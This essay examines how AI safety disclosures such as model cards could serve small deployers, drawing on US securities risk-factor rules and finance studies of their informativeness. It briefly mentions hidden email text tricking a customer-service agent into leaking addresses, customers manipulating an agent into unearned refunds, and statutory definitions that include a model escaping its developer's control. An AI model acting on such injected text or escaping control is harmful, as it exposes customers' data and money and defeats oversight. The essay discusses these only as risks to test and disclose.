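# Making AI Safety Disclosures Useful to Deployers: Evidence from Securities Risk Factors

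## Risk factors, model cards and the duties to publish them

An AI safety disclosure is a document in which a company that trains an AI model reports how it tested the model for harmful behaviour, what it found and what it did in response. The usual forms are the model card and the system card. Many potential readers are small businesses that build products on models they did not train. US public companies have been writing comparable disclosures for much longer. Since 2005 their annual reports have had to include a "risk factors" section describing what makes the company's securities risky. Researchers in accounting and finance have spent two decades studying whether investors learn anything from it.

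Suppose a furniture retailer with thirty employees wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, look up orders and issue refunds up to some limit. It has narrowed the choice to two or three models that it can rent over the internet. Price and speed are easy to find out, but the retailer also has more specific questions about safety. How often can a customer persuade the agent to issue a refund that isn't owed? Could text hidden in an email make the agent reveal another customer's address? Did the developer test the model with or without filters, and would the retailer get the same filters? Do results obtained in English hold for customers who write in Spanish? If a new version replaces the model, are the old results still useful?

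The retailer is in the middle of a chain that runs from the developer, through the deployer, to the people the agent deals with. The developer, which buyers often call the vendor, trains a model and offers it to others. The deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. Sometimes a software company builds the agent on a developer's model and sells it to the retailer, in which case the software company and the retailer are both deployers. The developer holds the test results, while the deployer knows what the agent will have access to and who will write to it. The customers bear much of any harm, but almost none of them will read a safety document. A disclosure therefore protects them mainly through what it leads the deployer to do, such as picking another model, lowering the refund limit or having a person approve unusual cases.

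A large bank can run its own tests and question the developer during contract talks. The retailer is a small deployer with no staff to test models or negotiate with developers, so it depends far more on what the developer has chosen or been required to put in writing.

### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results broken down by groups of people and by conditions. Its intended readers include software developers who build on a model's output and organisations deciding whether to adopt a model.

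A model card in this sense describes one model. A system card is usually longer and covers a released model together with its safeguards (measures such as filters or monitors meant to prevent harmful behaviour), the developer's safety evaluations, and the decision to release. A safety evaluation tests whether a model does something harmful, or whether somebody can make it do so. The difference between the two cards matters most when a product has several parts. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from tairc, a small research organisation, gives the example of OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and some smaller fallback models. The card's main evaluations covered only particular models among these, so a reader who took the results as a description of the whole product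 would have been somewhat mistaken.

Organisations use these labels loosely. Anthropic uses "system card" for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the reasons for releasing it, which is close to the sense above, while other organisations use it for descriptions of an application's architecture. According to tairc, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that such documents vary so much in breadth and depth that readers struggle to compare them, or to tell whether a missing fact is unknown or just omitted.

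A system card normally describes the developer's system. The retailer's agent is a different system that combines the same model with the retailer's instructions, its order database and a tool that pays out money. Adding such a tool can change the risk a good deal even if every sentence of the model card remains true.

### Risk factors in the annual report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, asked companies to disclose risks in their offerings long before it asked them to do so every year. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) traces the rule to 1964 guidance, which advised companies selling "speculative" securities to include short paragraphs on the main risks in the prospectus, the document that accompanies an offering. In 1982 the SEC required this for all offerings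 under Item 503 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for the parts of a filing other than the financial statements.

Companies had to disclose risk factors only when they offered securities. Somebody who bought shares on an exchange years later could look up the old prospectus, but the rule did not require companies to give that buyer an updated account of the risks. The SEC (2005) changed this with reforms that took effect on 1 December 2005. Parker Poe's *Securities Offering Reform* (2005), written for the law firm's clients, explained that companies now had to include the same risk factors in Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file, leaving out only what concerned a particular offering.

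Paul Atkins, who was one of the commissioners and now chairs the SEC, said in a February 2026 speech that they had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*). For *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), SEC officials measured the risk sections of 100 companies randomly sampled from 2018 filings and found a mean of 15.26 pages and a median of 13.5. The sample included offering documents as well as annual reports, so it does not measure the 10-K alone, but the gap between expected and actual length is too wide for that to explain much of it.

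In 2020 the SEC tried to fix the problem by revising the rule, by then numbered Item 105, to change the layout and wording of risk factors. The revision took effect on 9 November 2020 and made three changes. Companies had to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. They had to group the risks under headings, with any generic risks at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section was longer than 15 pages, they also had to include a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. The SEC estimated that about 40% of companies were over that length, and it expected some of them to cut their text to avoid writing the summary. For an annual report, it estimated that the summary would add about 40 minutes of work and the cuts would save about 2 hours 40 minutes, averaged across filers.

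According to Atkins, that bet mostly failed. Some companies may have cut their sections to under fifteen pages, he says, but many more kept the long text and put a summary on top, and at many large companies the section grew. His account calls for some caution because he chairs the regulator and wants to change the rule. But Ormsbee and colleagues, lawyers for investors who oppose the changes he has in mind, agree that most companies have kept their disclosures extensive since 2020.

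The Code of Federal Regulations' *(Item 105) Risk factors* currently requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky", to explain concisely how each risk affects the company or its securities, and to write in plain English. It discourages risks that "could apply generically to any registrant" (a company that files with the SEC). The version before 2020 also discouraged generic risks, so that rule was already in effect when companies wrote the long sections that the SEC set out to shorten. However, the rule did not forbid generic risks, and liability law gives companies separate reasons to write at length.

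Whether a fact is "material" under the rule depends on the reader. Under a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling, which Ormsbee and colleagues cite against Atkins, a missing fact is material if there is a good chance that it would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. A similar test for system cards would have to settle whose decision counts, since a fact that matters a great deal to the furniture retailer may not interest a biosecurity official, and vice versa. Anyone designing a common form for AI models would also have to decide whether to prescribe exactly what companies must report, as the SEC did for its own rule. In its 2020 release, the SEC granted that prescribed reporting could make disclosures easier to compare and verify, but declined to require it because risks differ so much between companies and because investors might rely too heavily on a prescribed measure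 that missed what was material.

The smallest companies are partly exempt, because the SEC does not require "smaller reporting companies" to include risk factors in the 10-K. Atkins has suggested a separately published list of risks common to most companies, and new protection from liability for companies that omit those risks. In April 2026, Ormsbee and colleagues noted that no formal rule change had followed.

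### Who must publish AI safety information

Until recently, US developers published model cards and system cards voluntarily. California was the first state to require this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The act covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

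The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what they owe. Before or at the release of a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a means of contacting it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
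- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also use the transparency report to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety framework. The framework is a separate public document on how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and the developer must review it every year. A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report.

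Most of what the retailer wants to know falls outside these lists. The languages, intended uses and restrictions would help a little. The summaries of results concern catastrophic risk, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines in terms close to California's. A model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An agent that gives away refunds or leaks a few hundred addresses falls far below this threshold. A developer may well report tests for such failures in its card, but these statutes don't require it to.

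New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its list of contents for the transparency report matches California's nearly word for word, and it also accepts a system card. However, New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and both let developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions where they can.

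Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028. Its transparency report requirement is much the same as in the earlier laws, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that a model card can satisfy it. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits.

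None of the three transparency reports has the deployer as its particular reader. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors led by Scott Singer, describes the aim of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that mandatory disclosures should inform the government and the public. The retailer belongs to the public and can read whatever appears on a developer's website, but no clause entitles it to more. Nor does it owe a report of its own: Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies which only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the New York law. (The statutes use the verb "deploy" for what a developer does when it makes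 a model available to others, which invites confusion with the deployer.)

Deployers do not receive some of the most interesting information. In New York, large developers must send a state office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Incident reports go to the same office, and the New York State Senate's text exempts them from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a retailer would not necessarily learn from it that the model it uses had been involved in one.

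The EU AI Act of 2024 differs by including duties towards firms further down the chain. It calls a firm that builds a system on somebody else's model a "downstream provider" and keeps "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished system; both are deployers in the wider sense above. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to draw up documentation, keep it current and make it available to downstream providers. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum content, and a voluntary code of practice supplies a form for it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Openly licensed models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the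 Act to treat them as a systemic risk, so a retailer that picked a small open model might get no documentation under this article.

Article 13 also requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to give deployers instructions for use. These must include the accuracy deployers can expect and the known circumstances in which the system may cause harm. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. An ordinary customer-service agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the retailer has more to gain from Article 53, regardless of when Article 13 takes effect.

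| Duty | Intended reader | Where and from when |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for firms building on a general-purpose model | Deployers | EU, 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Instructions for using a high-risk system | Deployers | EU, 2 August 2026 as adopted; postponement proposed |
| Transparency report on a new frontier model | The public | California, 1 January 2026; New York, 1 January 2027; Illinois, 2027–28 |
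| Published safety framework | The public | The same three states |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State offices, in confidence | California and New York |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | State offices | The same three states |
| Full technical documentation, on request | EU and national authorities | EU, 2 August 2025 for new models |

A US retailer with no business in Europe has no right to the documentation in the first row. A developer that has already written it for European customers might share it with everyone, since the extra cost is small, but it does not have to. Most small US deployers therefore have only the public card, and the statutes let the developer decide nearly everything that affects how useful that card is. The SEC's rule went further by calling for concise, plain and company-specific text, yet the resulting sections were still several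 times longer than the SEC expected. We can't judge from length alone whether investors learned anything from them. We also need to know which features made risk factors useful or useless to readers, and whether the same features matter in a card that a retailer consults before letting an agent issue refunds.

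## Whether risk factors inform investors

A disclosure is informative if it changes a reader's well-founded beliefs or decisions. The definition includes "well-founded" because false statements can also change beliefs a great deal. A disclosure can be true or complete and still be uninformative. The furniture retailer already knows that a model may occasionally give wrong answers, so it will set the same refund limit after reading a developer's warning about them. A list of forty ways an agent can go wrong gives the retailer no reason to prefer one model to another if it doesn't show which ones happen often. Readability helps, but a plainly worded sentence can still be uninformative, and a dense table of test results can settle the choice for someone who knows how to read it.

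Suppose the retailer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak at resisting customers who try to trick it into giving refunds. If 90% of the cards for strong models contain a certain warning, and so do 90% of the cards for weak ones, finding the warning should leave the odds at one to one. Now suppose the card describes a test in which fewer than one in 200 attempts succeeded, and developers could truthfully report this result for 60% of strong models but only 5% of weak ones. Because the result would appear much more often for strong models, finding it raises the odds that this model is strong to 60 to 5, or twelve to one.

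Whether a statement informs readers depends on what they know, since somebody who has already seen the test results learns nothing from reading them again. A statement can also inform readers without changing their best guess, by giving them good reason to be more confident in it.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers mostly use prices and trading to judge whether a filing informed investors, since they can't ask thousands of investors what they learned. The usual method is the event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return it would probably have had otherwise. Here the event is the day a company files its 10-K.

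Say a company files on a Tuesday. The researcher picks a short window, often the three days from Monday to Wednesday, and uses the previous year's prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. In this made-up case it has tended to rise 1.2% whenever the market rose 1%, with no drift of its own. Over the three days the market gains 1%, so the expected return is 1.2%, but the share falls 0.8%. The difference is the abnormal return:

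abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −0.8% − 1.2% = −2.0%

A single abnormal return means little. If the share's three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, a move of 2 points is ordinary. The researcher therefore repeats the calculation for many filings, say 400. If the returns are independent and all have that same standard deviation, the standard error of their average is 2.6/√400 = 0.13 points. An average abnormal return of −0.5% would then be nearly four standard errors from zero, which is too far for chance to be a good explanation.

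Investors may have reacted to something other than the risk factors, since a 10-K also contains accounts, management's discussion of results and other information. So the last step is to check whether the reaction was larger at companies whose risk sections had more text, detail or changes, after allowing for other news such as surprising earnings. Risk news may also lead some investors to sell and others to buy, with little effect on the average price, so researchers look at trading volume and volatility (how widely returns swing). They also use the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, which tends to widen when dealers fear that the other party knows more than they do.

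The calculation can make chance results look significant for two reasons. Many companies file in the same few weeks, so one piece of market news can affect hundreds of them at once, and share prices may swing more around an event than they did in the year before it. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for these problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier research, found no statistically significant average reaction across the market. It still found an average loss of 1.3% for data breaches. The benchmark can also distort the result. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), an article on shareholder lawsuits by the consultancy Brattle, gives the example of Intel and its rival AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD will rise, and Intel's loss relative to the index will look bigger than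 it was.

Even a perfectly measured price reaction shows only that somebody learned something from the filing and traded on it. A few professional investors can move a price, so almost every shareholder may have ignored the filing. Those shareholders still get some protection because others have corrected the price, but the retailer gets no similar protection when other people read a system card.

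Researchers also test whether risk factors predict later outcomes, such as volatile returns, falling profits or bankruptcy. This test works even if nobody has read the text. However, risk factors can predict these outcomes without giving investors any new information. A company with heavy debts will probably write about them and is more likely to go bankrupt, but investors could have seen the debts on the balance sheet. Studies try to account for what investors already knew by controlling for debt, size, past volatility and other factors, though no list of controls covers everything investors know.

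### The first years of the rule

Campbell and colleagues (2014) did the first large study of the new section, using annual reports from the years just after the 2005 rule. Companies that faced more risk by other measures disclosed more risk factors, and the kind of risk they faced affected how much of the section they gave to it. This is evidence against the view that every company was publishing the same list. According to *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures* (Chiu, Guan and Kim, 2017), the study also linked the disclosures to higher beta (how strongly a share moves with the market), higher volatility and narrower bid-ask spreads.

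The rise in volatility and the fall in spreads are consistent if investors learned that a company was riskier than they had thought but also became less worried that other traders knew something they didn't. Similarly, a retailer might guess that one in 500 attempted refund frauds would succeed, then read in a model card about a well-described test in which one in 100 did. It would have a worse opinion of the model but a much better basis for setting the refund limit.

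Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted risk-related sentences in the whole 10-K and measured how the count changed from year to year. Increases were associated with higher volatility and trading volume around and after the filing, and with more disagreement among analysts as they revised their forecasts. Kravet and Muslu concluded that the disclosures made investors see more risk. But the results were weaker for changes that set a company apart from others in its industry. This counts somewhat against the view that risk factors inform investors about the particular company, since one would expect distinctive changes to carry the most news about it. Investors may have been reacting partly to problems shared across the industry, which they could also have followed in the newspapers.

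Chiu and colleagues found the clearest evidence that the requirement itself had an effect. They studied credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default, for which the buyer pays a yearly premium called the spread. Part of the spread covers the expected cost of default. Duffie and Lando theorized in 2001 that another part compensates the seller for not knowing the borrower's true condition, and that better information should reduce that part. A risk section could therefore lower the spread by making the company easier to judge, or raise it by revealing that default was more likely than people had thought.

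The sample had 535 companies and 7,504 company-quarters from 2003 to 2007, split fairly evenly between the periods before and after each company first complied. Chiu and colleagues found that spreads were 8.7% lower once the risk section was in place, after controlling for debt, profitability, credit rating, default risk and other factors. For a company whose debt had cost $100,000 a year to insure, that would save about $8,700. An analysis of quarterly changes put the reduction at 17.5%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

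Spreads fell across many companies in the middle of that decade, and a simple comparison of before and after could easily have picked this up. Chiu and colleagues ran several checks against it:

- Spreads also fell in the three days around the filings themselves, when there was less time for other causes to act.
- US companies' spreads fell relative to those of similar Canadian companies, which the rule did not cover.
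- Pretending that the rule had started in 2004 produced no effect.
- The effect was larger at companies that had not already published risk factors voluntarily.

The Canadian comparison can't rule out other changes that affected only US companies at the time, including the rest of the 2005 reforms. Still, if the section had given investors no information, it would be hard to explain the result of the last check, or why a company's first risk section had about five times the effect of later ones. Information is most useful when it's new, and the first section contained several years' worth of new information.

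Although having a section lowered spreads, they rose when the section became longer or used more risk-related words. Words about the company's own risks and its finances had this effect, while those about the wider economy, lawsuits and tax seemed to matter less. Lenders can learn about the economy elsewhere. The benefit of the section was greater where analysts disagreed more about a company's earnings, where the business was more complicated, and where the text scored better on a standard readability formula.

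These results come from a market where nearly all trading is between large institutions. Such investors often have private sources and might have had no use for a public document, so the results are more impressive in that respect. But they are a poor guide to what a reader without expertise would learn from the same document.

### After the financial crisis

All three studies relied mainly on data from before or around the 2008 financial crisis. By 2013 the SEC was worried that disclosures had stopped working well, while academics were still publishing evidence that they worked. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, suspected that the SEC's concern and the academic evidence applied to different periods. They compared market reactions in 2006–2008 with those in 2009–2014.

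In the earlier period, Beatty and colleagues confirmed the previous findings that prices of shares, options and bonds all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures. In the later period, the reactions fell significantly. They separated new, repeated and discontinued disclosures and found that the decline came from disclosures companies had added that year and, in the option and debt markets, also from those they had dropped. Repeated text, which investors might have stopped reading, didn't drive the decline.

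This makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the novelty of the 2005 rule wearing off. Chiu and colleagues showed that novelty mattered, but a risk factor that first appears in 2012 should still be news to investors if it describes a new danger. Perhaps many of the added risk factors didn't describe new dangers. Companies may have been adding risks that a law firm recommended, a competitor had listed, or had embarrassed another company during the crisis. Beatty and colleagues suggested that a greater fear of lawsuits might explain the decline.

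Another possibility is that 2006–2008 was the unusual period. The same text may provoke a larger reaction in a crisis, when investors want to know about risks they would ignore in a calm year. Another result from Beatty and colleagues suggests that this isn't the full explanation. They compared risk disclosures with companies' later Altman Z-scores, which combine several accounting ratios into a measure of bankruptcy risk. That link also weakened significantly after the crisis, and it doesn't depend on how nervous investors were or whether they read the disclosures. A calmer economy gives any text fewer failures to predict, but the two declines together suggest that the disclosures had become a worse guide to risk.

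Cybersecurity disclosures followed a similar pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after the SEC published guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Individual warnings were no less true, but they appeared at nearly every company and so were less useful for identifying the companies most at risk.

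That is an uncomfortable precedent for requiring developers to list AI risks. A developer's voluntary warning about a weakness may be informative because other developers, whose models lack the weakness, don't include it. If a rule leads all of them to include the same warning, the retailer can no longer use it to tell the models apart. Requiring test results avoids this problem as long as the results differ between models and developers report them honestly.

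### Changes from one year to the next

If most of a risk section repeats last year's, one approach is to look only at what changed. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) did this for quarterly and annual reports in general, measuring how similar each report was to the company's earlier one. One of their four measures counts the fewest edits needed to turn one document into the other, and another divides the number of added and deleted words by the total (NBER, *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*).

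*Lazy Prices* then tested an investment strategy that buys shares in the companies that changed their text least and bets against those that changed it most. The *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* describes the method for the risk factors section in 2003–2014. The strategy sorts companies into five groups by how much their text changed. Their shares enter the portfolio in the month after the report appears and stay for three months. For this section, the strategy earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what the market and other common sources of return would explain. Changes to the 10-K also predicted business outcomes, including earnings, profitability and bankruptcies.

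The size of the return deserves some scepticism. For changes to the whole report, LeCompte, who summarises finance research for investors, gives a range of only 0.18% to 0.55% a month. The risk section's return has a t-statistic of 2.76, according to Alpha Architect (2016), an investment firm. That is above the conventional threshold of about 2, but the return is the largest of many results in the study, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect somewhat. The direction is less doubtful, because companies that rewrote their reports later did worse on several measures besides their share price.

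Cohen and colleagues also found no price reaction when the reports came out. The news in them took months to affect prices, and the researchers concluded that investors were inattentive. An event study of those filings would have found no reaction and might have led someone to call them uninformative, although an investor who carefully compared the two years' text could have learned a good deal. A missing reaction can therefore mean that a document contains nothing new, or that it contains something new where few people look.

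This complicates the story of decline after the crisis, because weaker reactions in 2009–2014 might partly reflect weaker attention. However, inattention can't explain why the text also became less closely related to bankruptcy risk. *Lazy Prices* pools its years, so much of its result may come from the earlier ones. Most likely, risk sections still contained useful changes after 2008, but mixed with many more that meant little.

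A change in a company's risk factors can be informative even when the full text isn't, because the easiest way to write the section each year is to copy the last version. Someone has to decide to change the wording, and lawyers usually have to approve it, so a change is a sign that something happened. The risk factors that stay the same may be true and important, but investors have had a year or more to take them into account. A deletion can matter as much as an addition. If a company stops warning that it depends on a single supplier, it may have found another one.

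Some edits give investors no new information, though. Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, tried to separate substantial changes from rewording. They split each section into individual risks using the headings that companies must give their risk factors. They then used software to compare each risk with all those in the previous year's report, and treated two as the same if their wording was more than 85% similar. They counted risks without a match as added or removed.

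Lyle and colleagues studied 33,797 annual reports from 2006 to 2019. The average risk-factor section listed 32 risks. The fifth of companies that changed their lists the most added or removed an average of 15.8 risks in a year, while the fifth that changed them the least averaged less than one. The researchers paired companies from these two groups that were in the same industry, filed at the same time and were similar in size, debt, past volatility and other respects.

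Their outcome measure was the variance risk premium. Option prices imply a forecast of how much a share price will swing, and this forecast is usually higher than the swings that follow. Investors pay the difference as a sort of insurance premium, and they should pay more when they are unsure how risky the company is. The premium therefore captures uncertainty about risk, which can fall even if the risk itself is high.

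Companies with many changes had a lower premium. On average, options on their shares implied about 51% more variance than the shares were later estimated to have, compared with about 58% for companies with few changes. The gap shrank slightly when Lyle and colleagues added controls, but remained statistically significant. It also appeared when they compared the top and bottom thirds, or halves, of the sample. They found no significant relationship between the premium and the change in the section's total length.

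That last result is useful because much of the debate about risk factors has been about page counts. A company can add two pages by elaborating on old risks, or replace five old risks with five new ones without changing the length. Only adding new risks in place of old ones seems to have been associated with lower uncertainty. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, likewise found larger market reactions to filings with more specific risk factors.

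Lyle and colleagues cannot fully show that the disclosures caused the difference. Companies that revise their risk factors thoroughly may also answer analysts' questions well, and matching companies on size and debt wouldn't control for that. Their method counts additions and deletions together, so it doesn't distinguish a company that disclosed five new dangers from one that dropped five obsolete ones. And since they pooled data from 2006 to 2019, their finding is consistent with a decline during that period.

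A hedge fund can have software compare two years' filings for every listed company, but when a developer replaces a model and publishes a long new card, a retailer with thirty employees is unlikely to compare it line by line with the old one. A short list of what had changed, and whether the change was in the model, the safeguards or only the test, would give the retailer the information most likely to affect its decision.

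### AI risks in risk factors

AI is now a common subject of risk factors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A mention of AI therefore distinguished a company from most of the index in 2023 but not in 2025.

The amount of disclosure still seems related to risk. Researchers writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found that companies disclosing more AI risks had more volatile shares, and that option prices implied higher future volatility. *Empirical evidence on the consequences of competition-related 10-K language* found a comparable link between what companies write about competition and the competitive risk they face. Neither finding shows that investors learned about the risk from the filing. A company that depends heavily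 on AI will write about it and have a more volatile share price, and its investors probably knew about the AI when they bought the shares.

A better test is how share prices react when a disclosed risk comes true. If investors learned of the risk from the disclosure, the price should already reflect it, and the incident should move the price less. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risks involved. Jiang and colleagues' report is a four-page article in the magazine *EFMD Global Focus*.

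Informative disclosures would produce this pattern, but so would at least three other things. Companies that disclose more may be larger, so that one chatbot's failure matters less to their total value. They may also tend to disclose familiar kinds of failure, which investors expect with or without a warning. Finally, a prior warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue over an incident, so the company stands to lose less money even if nobody read the warning. Comparing the same company's incidents before and after it began to disclose a risk would address the first explanation but not the other two.

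Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned of the relevant risks before AI incidents occurred. They collected 1,901 incidents involving companies with SEC filings from before and after the incident, and used language models, checked against human coders, to sort incidents and risk factors into the same 24 types of risk. For 44.8% of the incidents, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. For half, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next report. Only about 1% of incidents led to a revision of the company's risk factors that referred to the specific incident.

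Any sentence about the right type of harm counts as a match of this kind, so a match is weak evidence that the disclosure informed anyone. Allmendinger and colleagues checked a sample of the matches and found nearly all of them valid, meaning that the passage described the harm that later occurred. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would have given an investor little idea which product was likely to fail.

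## Boilerplate in risk factors and in AI safety documents

People who call a risk section boilerplate may mean that the company borrowed the wording from its peers, that the wording lacks detail, that it hasn't changed since last year, or that it is too long. Critics tend to make all these complaints at once. Jon Lukomnik, who ran a research institute for investors, sent the SEC a January 2016 review by Ernst & Young of the risk factors at 50 large companies. Within a page, the review describes them as generic, repetitive, legalistic and lengthy. Many risk sections have all of these faults, but a section can have one without the others, and fixing one may not fix the rest.

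Suppose a developer's model card contains these sentences, all invented, about agents that handle refunds:

- "With filters on, 12 of 1,000 attempts to obtain an unearned refund succeeded." If developers had agreed to report a common test in exactly this form, nearly every word would also appear in competitors' cards. Yet the result is new and belongs to this model alone.
- "Our model has a curious mind, and curious minds sometimes wander." Neither this developer nor any other has published the sentence before, but it is as true of one model as of the next.
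- "The agent grants unearned refunds about three times as often in Portuguese as in English." The developer printed the same sentence last year and hasn't fixed the fault, so it would be wrong to leave the sentence out because it is old.

If the developer also added an appendix with the full text of all 1,000 attempts, the card would become very long, although every page of the appendix might be new, detailed and unlike anything in another card.

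Readers lose the most when detail is missing, so it makes sense to reserve "boilerplate" for wording that would be equally true of most other companies or models. Wording that many peers share can be called "standardised", whether or not it contains detail. By these definitions, the sentence about curious minds is boilerplate even though nobody copied it, and the sentence about the refund test is only standardised.

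Investors learn little from wording they read last year. The furniture retailer, however, is choosing its first model and has read no earlier model cards, so the Portuguese result is new to it no matter how many times the developer has published it.

### Measuring shared and copied wording

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, measured these properties separately in 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. They measured standardised wording by counting the words in every sentence that contained a four-word phrase used by at least 75% of all companies that year. They measured text carried over from the year before in the same way, using eight-word phrases that also appeared in the company's previous report. They also counted sentences that were repeated word for word within a report, and measured detail by counting names, dates and amounts.

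The median report had about 37,000 words. About 29% of them were in sentences with a widely shared phrase, 67% in sentences with a phrase from the previous year's report, and 6% in sentences that appeared more than once in the same report.

The first two percentages probably overstate the copying, because the measure counts a whole sentence as standardised if it contains one common phrase. "As a result of" is four words long and surely appears in most annual reports, so the measure would count all of this invented sentence as standardised, even though only one company could have written it: "As a result of the fire at our Ohio warehouse on 3 May, we lost stock worth $4 million." The measure can also miss copying, since a paragraph used by every drug company but no other companies falls short of the 75% threshold.

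Other researchers compare whole passages. A common way is to list how often each word occurs in two texts and calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of counts, a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared counts. The similarity is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Say a company wrote "we depend on one supplier" last year and "we no longer depend on one supplier" this year. The sentences share five words, so their similarity is 5 / (√5 × √7), or about 0.85. If the sentence were part of a 200-word risk factor that was otherwise unchanged, the score would stay above 0.99, and someone using it to look for changes could easily miss an important one.

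Comparing runs of words instead of single words helps with this problem. None of the new sentence's three five-word runs occurs in the old one, so the similarity on that measure is zero. In *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Anne Tucker, Susan Navarro Smelcer and Yusen Xia describe using both approaches on 23,828 mutual fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022. They found that funds reuse roughly 80% of their language on investment strategy and main risks from one year to the next.

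*Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* used a cosine measure to track yearly changes in the part of the 10-K where managers discuss the year's results. Companies edited this text more after larger changes in their operations, as the SEC intends. But over time the section grew longer, the edits became smaller, and the stock market reacted less to them.

Length is the easiest property to measure, but it is a poor stand-in for the others. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) studied more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the US. When countries required companies to adopt international accounting standards, annual reports became longer but less standardised. In the US, by contrast, the median 10-K roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, while the amounts of standardised and carried-over text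 both tripled, according to Dyer and colleagues.

Risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets accounted for virtually all of the US growth, and all three were unusually repetitive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a summary of an earlier version of the same research, reported that only risk factors seemed to give the market new information. Trading and prices responded to them in the three days around the filing, and they helped predict how strongly a share would later move with the market. The 2017 article doesn't test whether the text was informative, so this result deserves less weight than the word counts. But it fits the evidence that risk sections gave investors some information in the early years of the rule, when they were already long.

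### How boilerplate spreads

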